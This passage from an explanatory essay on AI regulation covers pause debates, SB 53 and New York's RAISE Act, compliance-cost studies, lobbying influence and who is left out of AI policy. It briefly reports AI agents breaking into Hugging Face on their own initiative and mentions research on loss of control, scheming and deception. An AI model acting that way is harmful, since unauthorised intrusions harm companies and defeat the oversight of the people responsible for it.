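Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation already know it often misfires, but expect a world without it to be worse. He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. He too had thought regulatory capture was the most likely outcome, and he wanted targeted rules that would be harder to corrupt. These would require companies to publish what their internal systems can do and explain in writing why they expect those systems to behave as intended. Richard Ngo, another researcher, was less confident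 in regulation. He thought that rules strong enough to satisfy people who put the chance of doom above 80% might themselves cause a catastrophe, through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies.

Another commenter asked why anyone who thinks governments are too short-sighted would trust companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that markets do look ahead. A farmer about to retire, for example, will not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. But the farmer has this incentive because buyers pay for good soil, and nobody pays an AI company for avoiding harm to strangers. Tabarrok's answer therefore fails for the risks in dispute, as he partly conceded when he called companies' incentives "very misaligned in important ways".

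The most precise exchange was between Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett, who put the chance of doom at not much more than 10%. Barnett pointed out that about 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent those deaths, a one-year pause would mean that about 0.7% of the people now alive die who would otherwise have lived, so it would have to lower the chance of doom by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for them. Kokotajlo accepted that figure for anyone who cares mostly about people alive today. He guessed that a year's pause at the right moment would lower the chance by more than ten points, while Barnett doubted the proposed mechanisms. A reduction of 0.7 points is 7% of the risk if the initial chance of doom is 10%, but less than 1% of the risk if the initial chance is 80%.

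Two people who both accept the danger disagreed about a pause because they had different views of how well it would work, and neither had to mention who would profit.

### Accusing the critic of not caring

The opposite error is to treat an objection to a rule as a denial of the danger. Tabarrok complained that concern about AI safety and support for government control go together much more than they should. Because the two do go together, a person's opposition to a safety bill is some evidence that they doubt the danger. But Mowshowitz, Ngo and Tabarrok don't doubt it, and anyone who assumed they did would miss what they say about how the bill would work.

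Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* gives a fair account of what critics said in 2023 about President Biden's executive order on AI, which singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They objected that the number was arbitrary and that AI is a general-purpose tool, like a hammer. They argued that a sensible government would let anyone buy a hammer and prosecute people who commit assault, rather than license every buyer. One of the critics was a board partner at the venture capital firm a16z, but that alone doesn't make the objections wrong.

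The critics' argument for prosecuting people after the event works for harms that are fairly small and have an identifiable culprit, such as a single assault. It works badly for a pandemic, because punishing the person who started one does not bring back the people it killed. So whether or not the critics care about safety, their argument is good against licensing ordinary uses of AI but weak against controls on the few models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

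If someone's good faith is in doubt, the best question is what evidence would change their mind. Casado has already given an answer, which is evidence of marginal risk. The attack on Hugging Face is arguably an example, since AI agents broke into another company on their own initiative. A critic who set that condition should now either accept some new rule or explain why the attack does not meet it.

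### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They add that the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November and reported that the share sale had raised over $81 billion.

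The signatories include safety researchers such as Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Nate Soares, but also Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls this a rare coalition. It was possible because the statement attributes the warning to Anthropic without asserting that the danger is real. People can sign because they believe the warning and think the company is reckless, or because they disbelieve it and think the company is hypocritical. The signatures don't show whether these 1,000 people accept the danger.

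Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. These interests matter little here, because readers can check most of the charges in public documents. Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer includes the promise to reduce risk whatever competitors do. The charge that Anthropic dropped it "quietly" is harder to defend, because the company published the new policy.

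The charge about regulation is less specific. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, while Sacks accuses it of wanting rules that are too strict for its competitors. Either behaviour could be called "self-serving", and proving either accusation would take the same evidence as any other claim of regulatory capture.

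Andreessen advised people to watch what AI developers do and not what they say. By that standard, Anthropic's participation in the AI race might suggest that its warnings are insincere. But competition can push a company to take a risk that it fully believes is real, as it did with the two companies in the earlier example that skipped their tests. Anthropic defends its own conduct in a similar way.

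Soares does not think this defence is good enough. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he admits he is not confident whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race seem necessary. His complaint makes sense only if the danger is real, so he would have less reason to object if Anthropic's warnings were merely advertising.

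## How to trace who gains from a rule

Nobody can judge whether Anthropic lobbies for "self-serving" regulation, as the signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement allege, without first working out who would gain from the rules it wants. A rule's title and its list of supporters are poor guides to this. A more reliable method has six steps:

1. State the rule exactly. Write down who must do what, by when, who is exempt and what happens to anyone who disobeys. "Regulating frontier AI" is too vague to trace.
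2. Choose a counterfactual, which might be no rule at all, an existing rule or a rival bill.
3. List the affected groups, including those without a lobbyist.
4. Trace five things to each group: money, access to the market, liability, information and discretion, which is the freedom to decide how the rule applies.
5. Separate the effects of the first year or two from the lasting ones.
6. Compare the result with the harm that the rule prevents.

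### Applying the steps to SB 53

The exact wording of a rule matters because it determines who must do what, as in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a copy of the law in a database of AI policy, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any developer of such a model must publish a basic report when it releases the model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Only a "large" developer, which together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

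The civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers, as Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Amodei's remark that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue is only roughly right, because a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has some duties, though it does not face these penalties for neglecting them.

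How burdensome SB 53 looks depends on what it is compared with. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law adds little work for them compared with having no law, and more for a large developer that had published nothing. For all of them, it is a lighter burden than SB 1047, the bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen points out that SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's annual outside audits, its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

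Having no rule also benefits some groups and hurts others, so it needs the same scrutiny as a rule. If no law requires testing, a developer that skips the tests may reach customers first, and a hospital that suffers an attack may have to bear the loss itself.

With no law as the counterfactual, the main effects of SB 53 look roughly like this:

| | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Lawyers and consultants who help companies comply | Large developers and taxpayers |
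| Market access | Researchers who would use CalCompute, a planned public computing platform | Nobody directly, since developers need no licence |
| Liability | Safety staff who report dangers, because their employer may not retaliate | Large developers that break the rules |
| Information | Customers, researchers and rivals, who can read the frameworks | Developers, although they may black out trade secrets |
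| Discretion | Developers, which define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk | People who wanted the state to set a limit |

Taxpayers belong in the table because running CalCompute could cost the University of California an unknown but potentially significant amount, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The public also learns less than the table suggests, because reports of safety incidents are exempt from California's public-records law and the state will publish only anonymised summaries of them.

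### A $5 million duty

Suppose a rule makes every AI company spend $5 million a year on tests and paperwork. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. Small firms may be at an even greater disadvantage than this because, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a large firm can afford a compliance team, while a small one has to pay consultants or build up the expertise from scratch.

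Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million reverses the comparison, because the small company now pays nothing while the large one still pays 0.05%. The heaviest burden falls on companies just above the line. A company with revenue of $501 million pays $5 million, or about 1% of its revenue, while one with $499 million pays nothing. If a company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar as profit, crossing the line leaves it worse off unless its revenue exceeds $525 million. Below that, it would do better to stay under the line by turning customers away or postponing a launch.

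A company could not avoid being "large" under SB 53 by splitting itself in two, because the revenue of affiliates counts. But a company whose annual revenue grew from $400 million to $4 billion in one year would not become "large" until the following January.

A threshold based on computing power depends on what a company trains, whatever it earns. The table shows the $5 million as a share of revenue for five invented companies:

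| Company | No exemption | Exempt below $500 million in revenue | Exempt below 10²⁶ operations | Exempt below either line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developer, $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Bank that trains only small models, $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-sized frontier developer, $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Start-up training a frontier model, $50 million | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
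| App maker that trains only small models, $50 million | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SB 53 uses both lines for its heaviest duties, as in the last column. Replacing the revenue line with a computing line would relieve the bank and burden the start-up. However, the 10% figure exaggerates the start-up's difficulty. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If the start-up spends $300 million of its investors' money on training, compliance adds less than 2% to that cost, which is unlikely to stop it from developing a frontier model.

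A computing threshold also covers different companies as technology changes. Cheaper chips let smaller companies cross it, while better methods let developers build capable models without reaching it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that ever larger pretraining runs, the first and traditionally most expensive stage of training, may no longer be the main source of new capabilities. SB 53 partly accounts for this by also counting computing power used in later stages. Thresholds also differ by place. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so a developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ would be over the EU's threshold but under California's.

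New York changed its test while drafting the RAISE Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), an earlier version defined large developers as those that spent at least $100 million on computing power, and it also covered smaller models derived from large ones. The version the governor signed in December 2025 uses $500 million in revenue, like California's. If the start-up spent most of its $300 million on computing power, it would have been a large developer under the earlier version but not the final one.

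The RAISE Act also charges large developers "pro rata" for the cost of running the programme. If the regulator divides that cost equally, it is another fixed cost, and the smallest of these developers pay the most relative to their size. If the regulator divides it by revenue, they all pay the same share of their revenue. Anyone tracing who gains from the rule therefore has to find out who decides how to divide the cost.

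### What researchers have measured

Real compliance costs are rarely as fixed as the $5 million in the example, and most figures for AI laws, including those here, are forecasts rather than records of what companies spent. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) cites an estimate of €7,500 for assessing one system under the EU's AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing a system into compliance, including the work of changing it. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that officials assumed California's rules on automated decisions would require 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year.

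The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, provides better evidence because economists have had years to study it since it took effect in May 2018. However, it covers more than 20 million firms, while a law on frontier AI might cover a few dozen.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used a global cloud-computing provider's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare how EU firms and similar American firms changed after the GDPR took effect. This design, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the law. After two years, the EU firms were storing 26% less data relative to the American firms. Using a model of how firms combine data with computing, the researchers estimated that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by 22% on average, with increases of 29% for the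 smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

So small firms did bear a heavier burden, but it was far less than 200 times heavier. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues also suggest that costs rise with size, from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. If those figures applied to the first two companies in the $5 million example, the large one would pay 0.7% of its revenue and the small one 3.4%.

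A law can make data much more expensive while raising a firm's total costs only slightly. For software firms, the cost of data rose by 28%. Because they spend far more on computing than on storing data, the combined cost rose by only about 5%. Data and computing make up roughly an eighth of a software firm's costs, so its total production costs rose by 0.6%. In manufacturing, production costs rose by less than 0.1%. Across all the EU firms in the industries studied, the increase still came to €18.1 billion a year. A lobbyist could accurately cite the large rise in data costs, and a supporter of the law could accurately cite the small rise in production costs from the same research.

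Frey and Presidente (2024) compared firms that depended more and less on European customers, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%, but their sales did not fall. The study leaves out multinationals, so it reveals little about the biggest technology companies. An earlier draft, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), estimated that profits fell by 8% across all the firms in the sample, with small technology companies losing almost twice that and large ones hardly affected. The two figures cover different groups of firms, but such estimates can change a great deal between versions.

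A rule's short-term effects can also differ from its lasting ones. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 as a simulated user in France, and recorded which outside technology companies each site used for purposes such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer of these vendors. They mostly kept the biggest ones, especially Google and Facebook, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. By the end of the year both changes had disappeared overall, though advertising was still 6% more concentrated than before the GDPR.

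It is hard to tell whether competition had recovered or the sites had stopped complying. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and websites had already been adding vendors for years. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to separate these explanations, so they give more weight to the first week's results.

A survey of companies misses some losses because the companies that would have been affected do not exist. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Their model of the market implies that, in the long run, the law reduces consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third. European apps also became less intrusive,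 according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, but the estimate of lost surplus does not account for the value of that change.

*A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and found modest gains in data protection, fewer start-ups, more concentrated markets, and costs that fell disproportionately on smaller firms. France's data regulator, CNIL (2025), objects that most such studies cover advertising and other digital businesses, where the law has the largest effect, so applying their results to the whole economy would overstate the costs. CNIL enforces the GDPR and has reason to prefer low estimates, but the figures for manufacturing support its point.

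*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that other countries can learn more from the mechanism behind these effects than from the size of the effects. Uniform duties burden small firms more than large ones, so a law should reserve the heaviest duties for the largest firms. This is a good argument for a revenue threshold like SB 53's, as long as the small firms are not the dangerous ones.

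### Weighing the burden against the harm prevented

Suppose the $5 million rule could apply to five large developers and 15 small ones. Each large developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 billion accident, each small one has a 0.05% chance, and the tests reduce each chance by a tenth. For a large developer, the tests prevent an expected $10 million of harm a year, twice what they cost. For a small one, they prevent $0.5 million, a tenth of what they cost. Applying the rule to all 20 developers would cost $100 million and prevent an expected $57.5 million of harm. Exempting the small ones would reduce the cost to $25 million and the harm prevented to $50 million.

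The answer would change if the small developers' models were as dangerous as the large ones'. Applying the rule to everyone would then prevent $200 million of harm, and the exemption would lose $75 million of net benefit to save small firms the same amount in costs. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but noted that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

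Regulators can also reduce the burden without exempting anyone. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies a principle of EU law under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is suitable if it reveals enough about the risk. It is necessary if any less burdensome test would reveal less, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what it reveals. The paper proposes judging that burden relative to the developer's size.

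In practice, this could mean starting with a cheap test. HonestCyberEval, a test of hacking ability, shows a model which part of a program contains a flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, so its developer could stop there. Only models that succeed would go on to more realistic and expensive tests. Several of the authors work for the European AI Office, which would have to make these judgements, and they admit that nobody yet has a good way to measure how much a test reveals. Still, a small company with a weak model would pay little, and low revenue would not exempt a company with a dangerous model from scrutiny.

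These totals combine different people's gains and losses. Each developer pays $5 million, while hospitals and their patients may receive most of the benefit, so an analyst might also apply distributional weights.

### Wilson's grid

Once someone has worked out who gains and who pays, they can also predict who is likely to fight over the rule. The political scientist James Q. Wilson developed a way to do this in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection in which his students studied government agencies to test economic theories of capture that he thought misguided (Contemporary Thinkers has a summary). He asked whether a policy's costs and benefits each fall on a small group or are spread across many people. The examples come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001):

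| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics, such as telecommunications rules | Entrepreneurial politics, such as closing a loophole |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics, such as spending on rivers and harbours | Majoritarian politics, such as higher welfare payments |

Stigler's example of oil import quotas, which enriched a few refiners at consumers' expense, is client politics. In entrepreneurial politics, a few losers have strong reason to resist while the many winners hardly notice, so the policy usually needs someone to campaign for it on the public's behalf. In interest-group politics, two organised sides fight each other. In majoritarian politics, almost everyone shares the burdens and benefits, so small groups have less reason to organise.

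SB 53 looks like entrepreneurial politics because a few large developers bear most of the costs, while everyone who might suffer in a catastrophe benefits a little. The bill's sponsors also fit this pattern. An analysis for the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. But this pattern does not explain why Anthropic supported the bill. Knowing what each developer was already doing helps, because a company that already publishes its safety framework may gain when its rivals have to do the same.

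A rule's place on the grid can also change. A uniform $5 million duty might begin as client politics, because a few established developers gain while many small firms and their customers lose. If the small firms form an association and hire a lobbyist, it becomes interest-group politics. So the grid is useful for forming hypotheses about who will organise, but not for determining who prevailed or whether the rule is worth having.

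### Did lobbying change the rule?

The two-part test for capture requires evidence that a company influenced the rule as well as gained from it. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) compares the three main ways political scientists look for influence. They can survey lobbyists and expert observers about who has influence, although respondents' beliefs may be wrong. They can measure preference attainment by comparing what each group wanted with what it got. Or they can use process tracing to reconstruct the steps that led from a group's request to the decision.

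In the earlier example, a bill starts with four outside audits a year and ends with one. Suppose that developers wanted none and a safety group wanted 12. Judged by what each side wanted, the developers seem to have won, because the law is one audit away from their goal and 11 away from the safety group's. But if the bill had failed, there would have been no audits. Compared with that outcome, the developers lost and the safety group gained an audit. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ according to whether researchers take account of what would happen if no policy passed.

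Preference attainment picks up influence that nobody can observe, such as through a private phone call, and it works for many decisions at once. But it counts luck as influence, for example if a company wanted fewer audits and the legislature cut them only because voters disliked the cost. Groups also exaggerate their demands to bargain, so their public position may not be what they want. And a company that loses on eight clauses out of ten may have won the only two it cared about.

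Groups can get what they want without lobbying, so *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) surveyed leaders of interest groups in eight European political systems, including groups that hardly lobby. If an inactive group does as well as an active one, lobbying may have made little difference, or officials may have anticipated what the inactive group would want, as Dür thinks the European Commission does with farmers.

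With process tracing, a researcher finds out what a group wanted, whom it contacted, how officials responded, and whether the decision changed afterwards. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders. Cowles argued that the group helped bring about the Single European Act, a 1980s treaty. Her evidence was that it had access to key decision-makers, its ideas appeared in their decisions, and the timing fitted. Process tracing gives a much better view of how influence works and lets the researcher check rival explanations.

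However, the records usually have gaps, and a researcher may wrongly treat a missing link as proof that nothing happened. Interviews fill some of the gaps but are unreliable, because lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to deny being influenced. Researchers also disagree about how to judge a group's influence. A forum of oil companies opposed a European fund to compensate victims of oil spills, and the fund was never created. A case study still concluded that the forum was not very influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür reasonably replies that a group that achieved its aims should count as highly influential.

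Dür concludes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, so researchers should combine them. For SB 53, they could start with the provisions of SB 1047 that it left out. One was a requirement for annual audits, so any developer that had opposed those audits got its way. But according to ZwillGen, SB 53 draws extensively on a report that the governor commissioned from experts after vetoing SB 1047. Researchers would need to know whether those experts had decided against an audit requirement before they heard from developers, and what reasons they gave. They could also compare SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that SB 53 does not.

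Even if both methods pointed to the developers, they would not prove that lobbying caused the change. A governor who met a company's lobbyist and granted the request might have already decided to do the same thing for other reasons. Evidence of the governor's plans before the meeting would help, as would a comparison with similar bills on which the company did not lobby.

### Common errors

- **Inferring intent from benefit.** Start-ups with large computing budgets and little revenue gained when New York changed its test. That doesn't show that they asked for the change, or that the governor made it for their sake. Aligning the law with California's would explain it equally well.
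- **Counting only firms.** A comparison of large and small developers leaves out the employees who can now report a danger safely, the taxpayers who fund enforcement and the customers who may pay higher prices. It can make a rule look like a contest between companies when most of its effects fall on other people.
- **Ignoring the people a rule protects.** They are easy to miss, because a company can state what it spent on testing, while nobody can identify the patients whose hospital stayed open because an attack never happened. Leaving them out treats the benefit of the rule as zero, and by that standard every safety rule that costs anything is a bad one.

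## How to find out who has been left out

The patients whose hospital stayed open do not appear in a company's accounts, but legislators may well have had them in mind when they required the tests. So it is not enough to call a group marginalised without saying where it is missing. A group that a policy affects can be absent from three places:

- the decision, if nobody who answers to the group can vote on the policy, veto it or bargain over it
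- the definition of harm, if what happens to the group does not count as a harm under the policy
- the evidence, if nobody has collected information about the group or the people deciding never see it

A group can be included in one part of a decision and left out of another. When a parliament debates whether chatbots are bad for children, the definition of harm and much of the evidence are mainly about children, but none of them can vote. When American hospitals used an algorithm to choose people for extra care, they had plenty of data about Black patients. But the algorithm used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm's measure of need missed care that Black patients had needed but not received.

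Some groups are left out for good reasons, which is why children don't vote and nobody consults extortionists about network security. But every absence should have a reason, and several methods can help find absences that nobody has explained.

### The problem implied by a policy

The Australian political scientist Carol Bacchi's method is particularly good at finding gaps in the definition of harm. In *Introducing the ‘What's the Problem Represented to be?’ approach* (2013), she starts from the premise that what people propose to do about something reveals what they think is wrong with it. Her example in *Why does WPR start from “proposals”?* is a training programme meant to bring more women into positions of influence. The programme implies that the problem is women's lack of training. It will do little good if employers are passing over women who already have the training.

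Bacchi asks six questions about a policy, which come down to these:

1. What problem does the policy imply?
2. What assumptions does this view of the problem rest on?
3. How did people come to see it this way?
4. What goes unquestioned, and could someone see the problem differently?
5. What effects does this view have, and on whom?
6. Who spreads and defends it, and how could others challenge it?

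For California's SB 53, the implied problem is that outsiders cannot see how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks, and the main assumption is that publicity will make these companies more careful. The history includes the veto of SB 1047. The fourth question is the most revealing, because SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model that wrongly rejects 10,000 job applicants one at a time would not meet that definition. One effect is that companies hire people to look for some harms and not others. The bill's sponsors defended its focus on catastrophic risk, and a group representing job applicants could challenge it.

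But another law may fill a gap in the first, and California has separate rules on automated decisions. Anyone using Bacchi's questions should check related laws before concluding that the state has left out job applicants.

Pham and Davies (2024), in *What problems is the AI act solving?*, applied the method to European policy. They found that the European Commission presented AI as both an opportunity and a threat, which made sorting its uses into risk categories look necessary. An official who thinks this way will ask how risky AI is in a welfare office, but may never ask whether the office needs it. However, the AI Act bans a few uses outright, so the categories leave some room for refusing AI.

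Chen draws a warning from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration defined Black Americans' right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". This definition made a more professional police force look like the solution and lawful violence harder to object to. Chen fears that the goal of "safe AI" will similarly leave campaigners arguing about audits when they really object to surveillance or to workers' loss of power.

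In *WPR and “intentionality”*, Bacchi discusses the complaint that the method neglects lobbyists and officials. The method does need to be supplemented here, because a list of the assumptions in a law does not show who put them there. Bacchi also writes that there are no "problems" in themselves, only problems as policies represent them. Taken literally, this goes too far, since a pathogen kills people however a government describes it. The method's questions are useful without this claim. Bacchi (2012) also tells analysts to apply the questions to their own work. Someone who asks who was left out is assuming that including those people would help, and it may not.

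### Auditing a consultation

A more mechanical method is to count. An auditor lists the groups a policy affects, then records who was invited to comment, who commented, whom officials quoted, and who paid for the research those officials relied on. Finally, the auditor compares the draft with the final text.

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, carried out most of such an audit for three public consultations on AI. The American one, for instance, was about open-weight models. These are the comments they could classify:

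| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 447 | 326 | 73 |
| From individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| From companies | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| From universities and research bodies | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| From charities and civil society | 15% | 5% | 4% |

Colombia's form asked people for their field of work, so the low figure for individuals partly reflects how the ministry classified them. The timetable is more informative. The ministry opened the consultation on 29 January 2024, two days after releasing its draft, and closed it on 6 February. Six days later, it published the final version, which had the same structure as the draft. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones.

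Counting commenters is not enough, as the American figures show. Individuals sent three-quarters of the comments, but most people answered only a few of the request's 52 sub-questions. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of American rulemaking in general, found that 63% of industry's comments were about economics, while individuals' concerns were spread across every subject, which weakened their influence.

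An auditor can also leave people out. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 American consultations about AI. They wanted to know what evidence people gave regulators, so they dropped 10,452 comments as too short, about 80% of them from individuals. This was reasonable for their purpose. But businesses are the largest group among the 2,664 comments that remained, and someone who saw only those would not know that individuals wrote most of the original comments.

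They also found that, at equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses, which complicates the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. Individuals cited 38% fewer sources than businesses. Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, but just 38 of them, including 13 civil society organisations, accounted for 55% of these citations. An auditor interested in funding should therefore look at particular organisations and not assume that only industry pays for the evidence it cites.

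Hearings are easier to audit because they have few witnesses. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Her own list suggests the industry was less dominant than that. Of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings, eight spoke for technology companies, five were academics, three represented the media and one was a state official. But nobody on the list represented a trade union, or people whom an AI system had refused a loan or a job.

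An auditor has to compare the comments with the final policy to find out whether they made a difference. The Trump administration received more than 10,000 responses when it asked the public about its AI Action Plan in 2025, according to Carvao (2025), in *People have spoken about Trump's AI plan*. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to compare the topics in the submissions with those in the plan. Individuals worried mostly about AI's effects on people's lives, while the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. This resemblance alone does not prove that the private sector influenced the plan. The plan went further on data centre permits than commenters had suggested, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*, so the administration evidently had ideas of its own.

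### Whose word counted

People can also speak at a hearing and not be believed. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker named two ways of wronging someone as a source of knowledge. Testimonial injustice occurs when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the kind of person they are. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot understand an important part of their experience, or explain it to others, because their group had too little say in shaping society's shared ideas. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment before it had a name.

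Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme, which reclaimed supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, is a good test of the first idea. Its software spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight of the year. If someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, the software treated them as having earned $500 a fortnight while unemployed, and calculated a debt. Officials expected people who denied the debt to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years before.

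Officials clearly gave the claimants' word too little weight. This was testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense if they trusted the calculation because they thought people on benefits were likely to cheat. If they would have believed a calculation over anybody's word, the procedure was bad but not prejudiced. To find out which, an investigator could compare the officials' response with, for example, how the tax office responds when a company disputes an automated calculation. The same caution applies to consultations. An official who discounts a comment without citations may be judging the evidence fairly, but someone describing what a system did to them is often the best evidence available.

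To find the second kind of injustice, an investigator asks which complaints fit no existing category. A courier may notice that two people get different pay for the same delivery and be unable to say what is wrong, because the complaint form has boxes for unpaid wages and rude managers but none for an algorithm that sets each person's pay separately.

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, use Fricker's idea to argue that Western companies and governments export their AI systems and rules to poorer countries, where people have to describe their lives in somebody else's terms. They mention chatbots with feminine personas, which some African scholars fear could bring in new expectations of women, as colonial rule did. The argument is plausible but rests on few observations. It also stretches Fricker's term. If a Kenyan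 official explains a local harm clearly and foreign negotiators ignore it, the problem is that they discount the official's testimony or have more power, not that the official lacks concepts. Each of these problems has a different remedy.

### Race in AI safety research

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (November 2026) examine whether AI safety research covers harm to Black people. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

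This result comes partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro counted a paper as safety research if it was about problems such as misalignment, misuse or loss of control of highly capable systems. They put most work on social bias under ethics, and say so. Under that rule, few safety papers could have mentioned race. They chose the definition because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action. Most companies' frameworks, though not Nvidia's or Cohere's, contain nothing that would stop a release because a model treats Black users worse. Cohere came last when Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' safety policies, so a framework can score badly on risk management and still include people whom most others leave out.

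Two other findings depend less on how the papers were sorted. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, and only three described the racial harm in the language of safety, even though safety measures sometimes caused it. Several papers showed, for example, that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. Three ethics conferences published 55% of the 254 papers but just 2.5% of all the papers, so researchers who attend only the big technical conferences will rarely come across this work.

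About 1% of safety papers used data from human participants, compared with about 10% of ethics papers, and 0.4% audited a system, compared with about 5% of ethics papers. A laboratory that tests its filter only on standard benchmarks may never find out whose ordinary speech the filter blocks.

Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not how severe the harm is. Their counts do not establish this, because researchers might instead draw the line by how many people a single event could kill, which would leave out most discrimination whoever suffered it. That rule still has unequal effects, and its defenders should explain why harm that accumulates slowly should count for less. The counts also show that safety papers rarely deal with catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception,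 dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Much of that work appears outside these conferences, and some work on race may too.

### Poorer countries

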